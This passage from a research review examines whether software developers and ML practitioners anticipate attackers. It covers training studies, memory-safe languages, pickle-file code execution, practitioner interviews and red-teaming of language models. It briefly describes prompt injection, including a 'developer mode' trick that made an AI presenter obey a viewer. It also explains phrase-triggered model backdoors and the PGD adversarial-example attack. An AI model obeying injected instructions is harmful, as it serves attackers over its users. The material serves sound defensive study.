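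Another weakness of the workshop was that the consultant, though persuasive about attacks, rarely joined in when developers discussed how to prevent them or how to fit security into their work. A developer who leaves such a workshop convinced that attackers are everywhere still doesn't know what to do differently in their job.

Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) reached similar conclusions in *Can Security Become a Routine?*. The group they followed understood security better after a test and training by consultants, but it handled the flaws as part of stabilising the product and did not change how it developed new features. Members said things needed to change but defended the way of organising work that prevented change. The two papers share three authors and describe a similar series of events, so they should not count as two independent failures.

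At Cyber Command, by contrast, security was everyone's job, and leaders turned the board of urgent tasks into a formal process with two-week deadlines. Weir's third workshop tries to give ordinary product teams some of the same support by helping developers persuade the people who set priorities. ML practitioners describe similar organisational barriers in interviews.

### Most developers get no such training

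Security training for developers may be less common than detailed trials suggest. In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) asked 962 people who regularly write software whether they had ever been offered training relevant to security or privacy in their working environment. Of these, 381 (39.6 per cent) said yes, but some of them described general advice for office staff, such as how to avoid phishing. Only 220, or 22.9 per cent of the whole sample, described training in writing secure code.

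Another 75 people said they had been offered training but left the description blank. Even if all of them had been trained in secure coding, the share would rise only to about 31 per cent. The researchers recruited mainly through social media, so the sample may not represent developers in general. If people interested in security were more likely to answer, the true share is lower.

The quality of the training varied greatly. Judging by their descriptions, 35 people received training continuously, while 31 had it once a year or had taken it only once. Only 11 mentioned continuing help from a mentor. One person had missed the training because of project pressure, and another said it consisted of signing a statement that they had read a document.

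Ryan and colleagues found no research designed mainly to test whether such training leads to safer code. Some studies touched on the question, with confusing results. Oliveira and colleagues wrote that taking security classes was highly correlated with developers' scores on a test with flawed code, but their own table gives a correlation of −0.313, which would mean that developers who had taken classes did slightly worse. In the first analysis of the Build It, Break It, Fix It contest, teams from the online courses appeared to do considerably better than the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086). Later papers cited the contest as evidence that training has little effect, but a large, uncertain difference does not support that conclusion.

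Ryan and colleagues also describe a software company where developers, like the dashboard team, at first struggled to apply their formal training. Their work improved as they discussed security every day and learned from problems in their own code, with the support of senior managers. This suggests treating a workshop as the start of a longer effort, though the company did all these things at once and so can't tell which of them helped.

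### A randomised trial with hospital staff

The best-controlled trial of security training in a workplace involved ordinary employees, not developers. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 staff at a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent them ten rounds of fake phishing emails. People who clicked on the link saw training material, unless they had been randomly assigned to the comparison group, which saw none.

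Training made very little difference. Across the trial, the failure rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the comparison group. There was no significant relationship between recently completing the organisation's annual security course and failing. Most people spent hardly any time on the training page.

People who completed an interactive version of the training fell for fewer of the later emails. But they had chosen to complete it, and someone willing to work through a lesson on phishing is probably more careful with email anyway. If the researchers had followed only these people, they might have concluded that the training worked well. Trials of developer workshops have the same problem when they recruit companies and teams that want to take part.

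Unlike the developer trials, the hospital trial tested unprompted detection, because the fake emails arrived without warning among ordinary work.

The trial shows that a widespread and sensible-looking form of training can have almost no effect, and that an organisation may not discover this without a comparison group. It does not show that workshops for developers fail. Recognising a suspicious email takes seconds, while a development team can discuss its own product for an afternoon and change the design. A page that appears after a mistake is also much weaker training than five hours with colleagues.

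### Bringing in outside attackers

A company could instead leave its builders untrained and pay outsiders to attack what they make, and the case for this is strong. Outside testers found 56 flaws in the dashboard, whose developers mostly knew little about security. In New York, 17 outsiders found three flaws in a day in a web service that a professional security organisation was protecting. Outsiders have practised attacking systems, and they don't share the builders' assumptions about how people will use a product. A company can also buy their time directly, but it can't be sure that a course will change anyone's habits.

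A penetration test finds only some of a product's flaws, so fixing those does not make the product safe. The test also usually comes after the main design decisions, when changes cost more. If the team keeps making the same kinds of mistake, the company has to pay for another test after each major release. Outside testers may also not know enough about the business to see who would want to misuse the product. At Weir's software company, it was the developers who realised that their customers were one another's rivals.

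Outside attackers can therefore replace much of the builders' skill at finding flaws, but somebody inside still has to fix the flaws and apply the lesson to the next feature. It seems sensible for builders to consider likely misuse during design and for outsiders to test the result.

A company that regularly has outsiders test its products could also record what share of the outsiders' findings its own developers had already raised. If that share grew from one test to the next, the developers would probably be learning to look for flaws themselves.

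## Measurements of released code after defaults and rewards changed

A company can also change its developers' tools rather than the developers, then count the flaws in the software it releases. These counts cover real products over several years, which few of the experiments and trials do. They do not measure adversarial thinking, but they show how much safety a company can gain without changing anyone's habits, and the gains from training can be compared with that.

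Counts of known flaws are easy to misread because companies usually change several things at once, and because the counts depend on how hard people look. A company that starts paying outsiders to report flaws will probably receive more reports even if its code is getting safer.

### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Much of Android, Google's operating system for phones, is written in C and C++. In these languages, the developer has to make sure that a program uses only the memory it has set aside. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and copies a message of 150 into it, the last 50 overwrite whatever is stored next, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can sometimes take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent this, partly through checks while the program runs and partly through compilers that reject unsafe code.

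Around 2019 the Android team started to favour memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors accounted for 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google's estimate for 2024, based on the first nine months, was 36. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply very roughly 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and 114 in 2024. Android grew in the meantime, but the other kinds of flaw evidently did not disappear as memory-safety vulnerabilities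 declined.

The drop was large even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, which leaves e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, of the vulnerabilities after five years. New code therefore has about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4.

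Suppose a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities, which last 2.5 years on average, and its developers add 400 a year. People also fix about 400 a year, so the total stays the same. If the developers then write all new code in a language that prevents these errors, the total falls to about 670 after one year, 300 after three and 135 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code. The estimate leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody ever finds, because researchers can only measure how long the known ones lasted.

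Google had no version of Android that stayed with C++ for comparison, and it was also making its older code safer during these years. However, a comparison between languages supports Google's explanation. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. A single case is a weak basis for a precise ratio, but even if that much Rust typically contained five or six such flaws, its rate would be about 900 times lower. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it, but that could hardly account for so large a gap. A difference in attitude is also an unlikely explanation, because many of the same developers write both languages.

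Developers also have reasons other than security to use Rust. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and the team undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

The one flaw in Android's Rust code was in an image decoder, in a section marked "unsafe". Developers use such sections, which make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, for operations that the compiler cannot check. Google found the flaw before release and is preparing a course on writing unsafe sections. Training is still useful, but it can concentrate on this small part of the code.

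Rust's own libraries also contain unsafe sections. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how a Microsoft laboratory used AI agents to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Some of these bugs could affect programs whose developers had written only safe code.

### Moving responsibility away from the developer

Google has applied the same idea to websites. Christoph Kern, one of its security engineers, argues in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that the rate of common vulnerabilities depends mainly on the languages, libraries and other tools that developers use. Teaching developers to be careful does not lower the rate enough, because even experts cannot be careful every time.

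In one of his examples, a developer notices that a program never frees some memory and adds a line to free it, but another part of the program, which the developer has never seen, still uses that memory. The developer knows the rule against using freed memory but has broken it anyway. Large programs contain hundreds or thousands of places where this can happen. Someone who handles each of 1,000 such places correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes.

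Kern's alternative is to make the mistake hard to write. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders with a database command that includes the name a visitor types. A visitor could type part of a command instead of a name and retrieve everyone's orders, an attack called SQL injection. Developers used to learn complicated rules for handling visitors' text. Google's database library instead accepts only commands of a special type, which developers can build from text in the program itself or from other trusted sources. Visitors' text has to be passed separately, as data. Code that mixes the two does not compile.

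Google uses similar types to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. Around 2014, large applications such as Gmail each had tens of these vulnerabilities a year. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) reports that hundreds of applications built with the safer tools now average less than one report a year combined. Applications that use the safe database library have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. A small team maintains these tools for thousands of developers.

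Google is reporting on its own products, and some flaws go unreported, but a fall from tens of flaws a year in one application to less than one a year across hundreds is too large to dismiss. Kern's claim that education failed has weaker support. His main evidence is that the same flaws stay near the top of industry rankings every year. Those flaws may persist partly because most developers were never trained to avoid them. In the survey by Ryan and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of developers described any workplace training in secure coding.

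Safe tools don't remove the need for adversarial thinking. Someone has to recognise which operations are dangerous, design a safe way to perform them and review requests for exceptions. At Google, specialists do this work for everyone else. Kern says that the tools protect only against honest mistakes. A determined programmer could rebuild a visitor's text one character at a time from letters already in the program, and the library would accept the result as trusted.

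### Models that run code when they load

ML practitioners often download models trained by others, usually from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which its creator saves in a file. Many creators have used pickle, a format built into Python that can store almost any kind of object.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* why this is dangerous. A pickle file is in effect a small program whose instructions Python follows to rebuild a saved object. One instruction can fetch any function available to Python, and another can run it on values stored in the file. These instructions normally rebuild the model's tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to fetch the function that runs system commands and give it a command that steals passwords. The command runs while the model is loading. The remaining instructions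 can then rebuild a working model, so a practitioner who tests its accuracy will see nothing wrong.

Loading an untrusted pickle file can run arbitrary code, and people have publicised this danger since at least 2011. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns about it.

In September 2022 Hugging Face released a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for running a function, so hidden code cannot start. Its drawback is that it cannot store the model's structure, which the user's software has to supply.

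### How far practitioners have switched

Several researchers have counted the formats in use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate for 2023, and *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) gives a count for 2024. Kellas and colleagues provide the next figure, and Qin, Li and colleagues provide the latest in *DITTO* (2026).

| Period | What the researchers counted | Share with pickle |
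|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Openly shared models (estimate) | 80% |
| 2024 | 22,834 model files on Hugging Face | 59%, including other formats classed as unsafe |
| March 2025 | 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in this period, with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% |

The direction is encouraging, but the rows do not form a single trend. The March 2025 figure counts every repository (a project page that may hold many files) with at least one pickle file. The last row covers only new repositories, so it shows what publishers do now and leaves out the older models that people still download. The 929 new repositories with pickle files included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

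Download figures can also overstate how often users load pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* reports that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. But according to Kellas and colleagues, about 1.7 billion of those 2.1 billion downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may have loaded the safe version.

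The counts also don't show that practitioners have started to think about attackers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. In 95.7 per cent of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, the owner had accepted a copy made by Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Of the repositories that adopted the format, 98.7 per cent also kept their old files.

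Anyone can ask the tool to convert a public model, and the model's owner then receives an offer of the converted file. Across about 35,000 repositories, owners accepted 13.9 per cent of the offers and left 83.5 per cent open. They accepted 93 per cent of the offers requested by Hugging Face staff. An open offer is not necessarily a refusal, because the owner may have abandoned the model or never seen the offer. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 per cent in 2023 to 30.6 per cent in 2024.

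Casey and colleagues read the discussions beneath 27 offers to find out why owners hesitated. The owners mainly wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported files that would not load or models that performed worse. One developer valued safetensors mostly because it loaded faster. In other online discussions, developers mentioned the danger of pickle. Casey and colleagues see the growing use of safetensors as a sign that developers are willing to address security problems. That may be true of some, but an automatic tool and faster loading could produce the same growth among people who never think about attacks.

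Even the conversion tool had a security flaw. It had to load each pickle file to convert it, and in February 2024 researchers from the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to hijack the service.

### A default that others can switch off

A safe file format protects users only if their software also rejects pickle, the unsafe format, because attackers can still use it. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, now restricts pickle files by default to a short list of approved functions.

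Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), at least one model would not load because it needed a function that was not on the list. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns the restriction off so that its models will load. Its users therefore lose the protection without choosing to. Kellas and colleagues attribute such choices to convenience and pressure from users, and training developers is unlikely to remove either.

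Hugging Face also scans pickle files and labels the suspicious ones. When Qin and colleagues tested its scanner on 706 harmless files, it flagged 177 (25 per cent). Users who see this many false alarms may learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. In a larger test, it caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

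In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools advertised as loading complete models securely. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run an attacker's code, including flaws in a setting called "safe mode" in Keras, another ML library. Their survey suggests that practitioners trust settings with reassuring names like this. Unlike safetensors, these tools try to restore the whole model, including its structure, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

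### Paying people to find flaws

Companies can also change rewards. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. These outsiders already attack software, and they are paid after the developers have finished their work. A developer who wrote flawed code usually gains nothing from the programme.

Bounties can bring in people who look for flaws, as the one-day trial in New York City did. Whether they stay motivated depends on how the company treats their reports. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026) describes sending 95 reports to Google's programme for Android and its own devices over about a year and receiving one payment of $250. According to Li-Yates, Google closed reports of eight flaws as duplicates or as not describing vulnerabilities, then later fixed those flaws in released software. This is one side of a dispute, and another researcher may have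 reported some of the flaws first.

The complaint is also relevant to the Android figures, because a company that wrongly rejects reports will publish too low a count of its vulnerabilities. An undercount would exaggerate the improvement only if Google had become stricter over the years, or stricter about memory errors than about other flaws.

Neither the New York trial nor Li-Yates's account measured whether bounties change the people who write the code. They might do so indirectly, since each report gives a developer an example of a vulnerability in their own work. A company with 40 products could test this by opening a bounty programme for 20 of them, chosen at random. A year later, reviewers who did not know which products were in the programme could examine the code written since it began. Counting outsiders' reports would not work, because the bounty itself would increase them. A bonus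 for developers who write secure code would be a more direct incentive, but the password experiments did not test one either.

### Flaws that no default covers

Kern's method starts with an operation that specialists know is dangerous and a condition that makes it safe. For a database command, the condition is that its text comes from a trusted source. In the spam filter described earlier, the dangerous operation is retraining on users' reports, and the condition is that the reports are honest. A compiler can check where text came from, but not whether a user's report is honest. Someone would have to think of the rival before the email company could build a rule against new accounts into its software.

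Safetensors has a similar limit. An attacker can train a model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, then save its weights as a safetensors file. The file will load without running hidden code, but the model will still give wrong answers when the phrase appears.

New attacks also appear in formats that specialists have studied for years. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by number instead of name, using a table that matches the two. Qin and colleagues found that an attacker can change the table while the file is loading, so that a harmless-looking number refers to a dangerous function. Existing scanners did not track these changes.

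Secure defaults work best where thousands of programs face the same danger, because one specialist's work can protect all of them. Evaluations of ML models are often one of a kind. The researcher who writes one decides what counts as success, how a program checks the answers and which files the model can open. A shared library could stop the model from opening the answer file, but only after somebody had realised that a model might try.

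## Interviews and surveys with people who build machine learning systems

Few experiments have tested whether ML practitioners foresee attacks on their own systems. Most of the evidence comes from asking practitioners what they know, what worries them and how they work.

### The first five studies

Five studies from 2020 to 2023 describe practitioners at a time when few of them built products on large language models. In the earliest, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a team at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security, sometimes the same person. They asked how the organisation protected its models and which attack would hurt it most. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their ML systems. (The paper's introduction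 gives 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that had not properly answered.) Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations, so the typical company was probably even less prepared.

In a pilot for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues asked 41 people at AI companies and 32 students to describe the threats they knew in their own words. The researchers used the answers to write a 25-question online survey, which explained four attacks and asked whether participants knew each one and had guarded against it. Average awareness was fairly low. It was higher among people who had worked with ML for longer, but not among those with more academic education. The explanations made it easy to claim familiarity with an attack, so true awareness may have been lower.

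*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examines how practitioners picture attacks. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals had turned them down. Participants first drew the steps of one of their own projects and discussed possible threats to it. The interviewers waited until after this discussion to describe particular attacks and ask how they might apply.

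*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, reports an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, more than the 83 surveyed by Boenisch and colleagues. It asked about attacks participants had encountered and how relevant they considered five known attacks. The researchers added a made-up attack, in which altered training data deletes the model, to see whether participants would worry about anything that sounded alarming. A few did, but overall participants rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks. The researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part, for example because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their field. The survey therefore probably underrepresents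 practitioners who never think about attacks.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, came closest to interviewing practitioners who did not expect questions about security. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a freelancing website, for a 90-minute interview, and the job offer did not mention security. The interviewers first asked about each person's education and current project, to see whether anyone would bring up security. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. The 12-person survey by Kakkad and colleagues is too small to add much to these results.

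### Mistaking attacks on models for ordinary security

Many practitioners who knew about attacks on models confused them with break-ins. Bieringer and colleagues asked about membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. One participant thought this was possible "only if you break in", although the attacker may only need to send the model questions. Another thought of malicious Python modules when asked about a "backdoor", but the researchers meant a pattern hidden in the training data that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer.

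This confusion can leave a system open to attack. One of the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues worked for a company that let outsiders use its models over the internet, so any user could try to feed a model misleading inputs. The practitioner believed that an attacker would have to get deep into the company's internal systems first. At a bank whose clients could send queries to its models, someone expected the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models. In the spam filter example, the rival opens sixty accounts without breaking into anything, so a stronger password policy would not help.

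Some practitioners also used defences without recognising them as such. Three of the 15 people in the Bieringer study had staff checking data or results, which makes poisoning harder, but for other reasons. A system can therefore be safer than its builder's understanding of attacks suggests.

Some of the confusion may come from the researchers' vocabulary. "Backdoor" has an older meaning in ordinary security, and a few of Mink's participants mixed up adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, a type of model with a similar name. Interviewers might get better answers by asking "Who could send your model false data, and why?" than by asking about poisoning.

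### Three barriers to defending a model

Mink and colleagues sorted the obstacles they heard about into three groups.

Practitioners have little reason to learn about attacks and few good materials to learn from. They mostly study what a project, an employer or a degree requires, which seldom includes attacks on models. The clearest exception was a data scientist in military work, who said of attacks, "we see it all the time". Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. No participant had encountered attacks on models in an online course. The three who had encountered them at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence for the data or the model. Others had come across the subject by chance in podcasts or blogs, which tended to describe attacks but not remedies. Research papers took too long to read and seldom explained what an attack would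 mean for a real product.

The second barrier is that practitioners cannot tell how much danger they are in. They routinely measured accuracy, but only one had checked a model for weaknesses to attack before release, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards. One data scientist gave colleagues a small incentive to think adversarially by telling them, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model", but the team seems to have been looking for unusual inputs that cause mistakes, not for ways an opponent could profit. A company that does not monitor for attacks cannot count its own incidents, and it is hard to learn about other companies' experience. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) that the reporting and collection of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards. The lack of known incidents then becomes a reason not to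 monitor, so companies continue to miss any attacks that occur.

Finally, organisations give practitioners little reason or opportunity to act. Usually nobody was assigned responsibility for attacks on models, and several participants assumed it belonged to someone else, such as "the security guys or the IT guys". Yet one participant said modellers and the information security team lived in "two different sets of worlds". The people who gathered data and those who trained models on it also knew little about each other's work. This matters for poisoning, because the attacker tampers with the data at one stage and the damage appears at another. Defences also take time and money, and some make a model less accurate. One participant, who made forecasts for a bank, said the bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money.

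Other studies found the same tendency to pass on responsibility, including among four of the 15 practitioners in the Bieringer study. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that companies renting ML services expected the provider to make them robust. Many security analysts likewise assumed popular libraries such as TensorFlow had already been tested against attacks. If developers rely on the security team and the security team relies on the library, it is possible that nobody has tested the system against attacks.

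Several of Mink's participants said they would use defences built into the libraries they already had. This is plausible, given how much secure defaults have achieved elsewhere. But interviews can show only what people believe or which obstacles they have met, not whether removing an obstacle would change what they do. People asked why they have not defended a model will look for a reason, and lack of time is an easy one to give. In the password experiments, what freelancers said they would do poorly predicted what they did.

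Surveys give some reason to doubt that knowledge alone would be enough to make practitioners think like attackers. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. But a later survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked practitioners how people could access their data and models, and found that knowledge of AI security made no difference to the answers. One possible reason is that a product's purpose largely determines who can send it data.

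### People who build AI agents

Developers of AI agents face prompt injection, a threat that the earlier studies did not cover. An attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. A developer interviewed for *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had seen a harmless case. A viewer commented "developer mode" to an AI presenter, then told it that it was a cat and should meow 100 times, and the presenter began meowing.

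Zhang and colleagues interviewed 28 independent developers in China, recruited mainly through social media, who build and release agents alone or in small teams. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Sixteen mentioned at least one kind of threat from a standard list, but only one raised prompt injection without the interviewer naming it. Eleven did not know about some attacks even after the interviewer had described them. Since the interviews were about security and privacy, the developers would probably think of fewer threats while building an agent.

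The developers thought about risk mostly from the user's side. They worried about wrong answers, content unsuitable for children and whether people would accept a camera. Like the lists of harms that people wrote with Farsight, these concerns cover who might get hurt but not who might cause the harm on purpose.

The results from IBM are more encouraging. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 of the company's developers, all from different teams building agents. Ten mentioned attacks on or damage to the tools and data their agents could reach, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. One developer's agent could use a confidential sales database and web search, but never together, so that it could not put secrets into a search query. Another developer had found during testing that an attacker could take over the machine the agent ran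 on.

Lee and colleagues chose people who had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, and gave them a list of risks to rate before the interview, so their findings do not show that practitioners in general have become more aware since 2020. Even in this group, nine of the 35 said agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance or expertise, and 15 described limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built.

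The developers ranked risks largely by their effect on the product's success, giving higher priority to those that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or its compliance with the law. Twenty-two developers mentioned the extra engineering work that safeguards require, and 12 said that safeguards could make an agent less useful, with one explaining that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

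Together, the two studies suggest that organisational structure is only part of the problem. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks, but many developers still saw some risks as outside their control. The independent developers had no other department to blame and at first accepted responsibility, but ten of the 28 then assigned some of it to others, mainly the companies that supplied their models and servers. One reasoned that firms such as OpenAI "have more responsibilities because their companies are bigger".

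### Are practitioners right to ignore these attacks?

Practitioners may neglect attacks on models because they rarely face them. If so, training them to think about these attacks would waste their time. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main threats to the analyst's organisation were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on ML looked "futuristic" by comparison.

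The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives this argument some support. Of the 139 participants, 24 (17.3 per cent) said that someone or something had got around their AI systems. Few of the cases they described were clearly attacks on a model.

| What participants described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Misleading inputs or tampered training data | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to ML | 6 |
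| Another ordinary attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the five cases in the top row include two in which self-driving vehicles misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused these on purpose. If all nine unclear answers described attacks on models, the total would be 14, or 10 per cent of the sample.

Suppose an attack would cost a company 100,000 euros, and a perfect defence costs 10,000 euros a year. The defence is worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent a year. Because the survey asked about attacks at any time, few of these companies appear to face a risk that high.

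Participants also gave sensible reasons for their lack of concern. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, which 14 people gave, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. One company, for instance, used only data from clinical studies it ran itself. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* supports them in part, because it found that researchers often assume attackers can alter more training data, or send a model more queries, than real systems allow. However, the same survey found that the basic assumptions behind all six attacks it examined were relevant in practice.

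These numbers are a weaker case for neglect than they seem, because people can report only the attacks they notice. If most companies monitor as little as Mink's participants did, many attacks will go unseen. Practitioners can also be wrong about who has access. In one of the poisoning cases that Grosse and colleagues collected, a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Keeping outsiders away from the data would not have stopped them, because they needed access to label it.

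An average also hides large differences between systems. Strangers have little way to attack a model that forecasts a company's sales from its own records, and little to gain by it, while criminals have an obvious reason to attack a system that approves payments. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who got past the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. One of Bieringer's participants had seen criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, though the criminals probably didn't know that researchers had a name for it. The spam filter is also exposed to attack, since it takes reports from strangers.

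Many AI agents are exposed in the same way because they read text written by strangers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners contributing to OWASP's list of risks ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although there were relatively few recorded incidents.

The argument therefore justifies many decisions not to adopt a defence, but not a failure to ask who could attack. The people who said that nobody outside could reach their data had answered that question in a sentence, with little effort. Someone who has never considered the question, or who thinks an attacker must first break in, may be neglecting a serious risk they have never weighed.

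### How red-teamers see their task

People who red-team language models look for attacks because that is their task, but what they look for depends on what they think the task is. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had created or reused collections of prompts designed to make models misbehave. The team found candidates by searching websites where researchers share data and papers, and invited 76 people, starting with those whose work was most widely used. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The team excluded projects about security exploits, so the interviews are weak evidence about red-teamers who test for those.

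Twenty participants saw red teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts for ones that worked. They judged their methods by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. They also wanted to cover many kinds of failure, which the success rate doesn't measure. For example, if 300 of 1,000 prompts succeed, the rate is 30 per cent even if all 300 are rewordings of the same five requests.

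The other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content. One looked for replies that contradicted earlier ones, and the other looked for hate speech that users had gotten a chatbot to produce. Both tasks were already familiar in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle text. These researchers started from a definition of a bad reply and measured how accurately they could identify one.

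Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the difference to earlier training, linking the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the detection view to NLP. Some participants fit this account well, such as a reinforcement learning specialist who called red teaming "a very hard exploration problem", a common way to describe work in that field. But only four of the 22 participants gave their background as machine learning or reinforcement learning, while 14 named language models or NLP. Since only two people held the detection view, most of those with the search view must have had other backgrounds than reinforcement learning. Training probably influences how people approach red teaming, but this sample cannot show how much.

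The approach affects which attacks people find. Nineteen of the 22 tested models with single messages, which misses any attack that needs several messages, however efficient the search. The other three studied longer conversations, in which a user can hide a harmful aim by approaching it gradually. These three included both people with the detection view, who had previously worked on dialogue.

Ten participants reused existing collections of prompts and often adopted their definitions of harm, which narrowed the search further. One said that a popular collection contained many rewordings of the same harmful action. Like the library that warned only about mistakes on its list, these collections help people test for problems somebody has already thought of.

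Professional rewards may also draw people away from this work. One participant with a machine learning background had little enthusiasm for rewriting prompts to defeat a model, feeling that it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". A researcher who needs to publish might care whether a successful prompt is technically interesting, even though an attacker would not.

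## The record of researchers testing their own defences

Researchers who publish defences for ML models have fewer excuses for missing an attack than most of the people described so far. They are experts in ML, they know that attackers exist, and reviewers expect them to attack their own defences before publishing, which is in effect a constant request to consider security. Other researchers have often repeated these tests, so there is a long record of how well the original researchers tested their own defences.

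### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A computer stores each pixel of a colour photograph as three numbers from 0 to 255. Under a common rule, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after such a change, but the model may label it a truck.

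An ordinary test measures accuracy, the share of test images the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly whatever permitted change an attacker makes to each image. If a model labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but an attacker could alter 45 of those 95 so that the model mislabels them, its accuracy is 95 per cent and its robust accuracy is 50 per cent.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, since even one of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with up to 17 permitted values. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that fools the model. If the search fails, either no such change exists or the search was too weak to find it. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, an attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Because a weak attack makes a defence look better,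 researchers testing their own defences have an incentive to attack them poorly.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, relies on the gradient of the model's error. The gradient shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would make the error larger. The attack moves every number a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats this many times. One common version is

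*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

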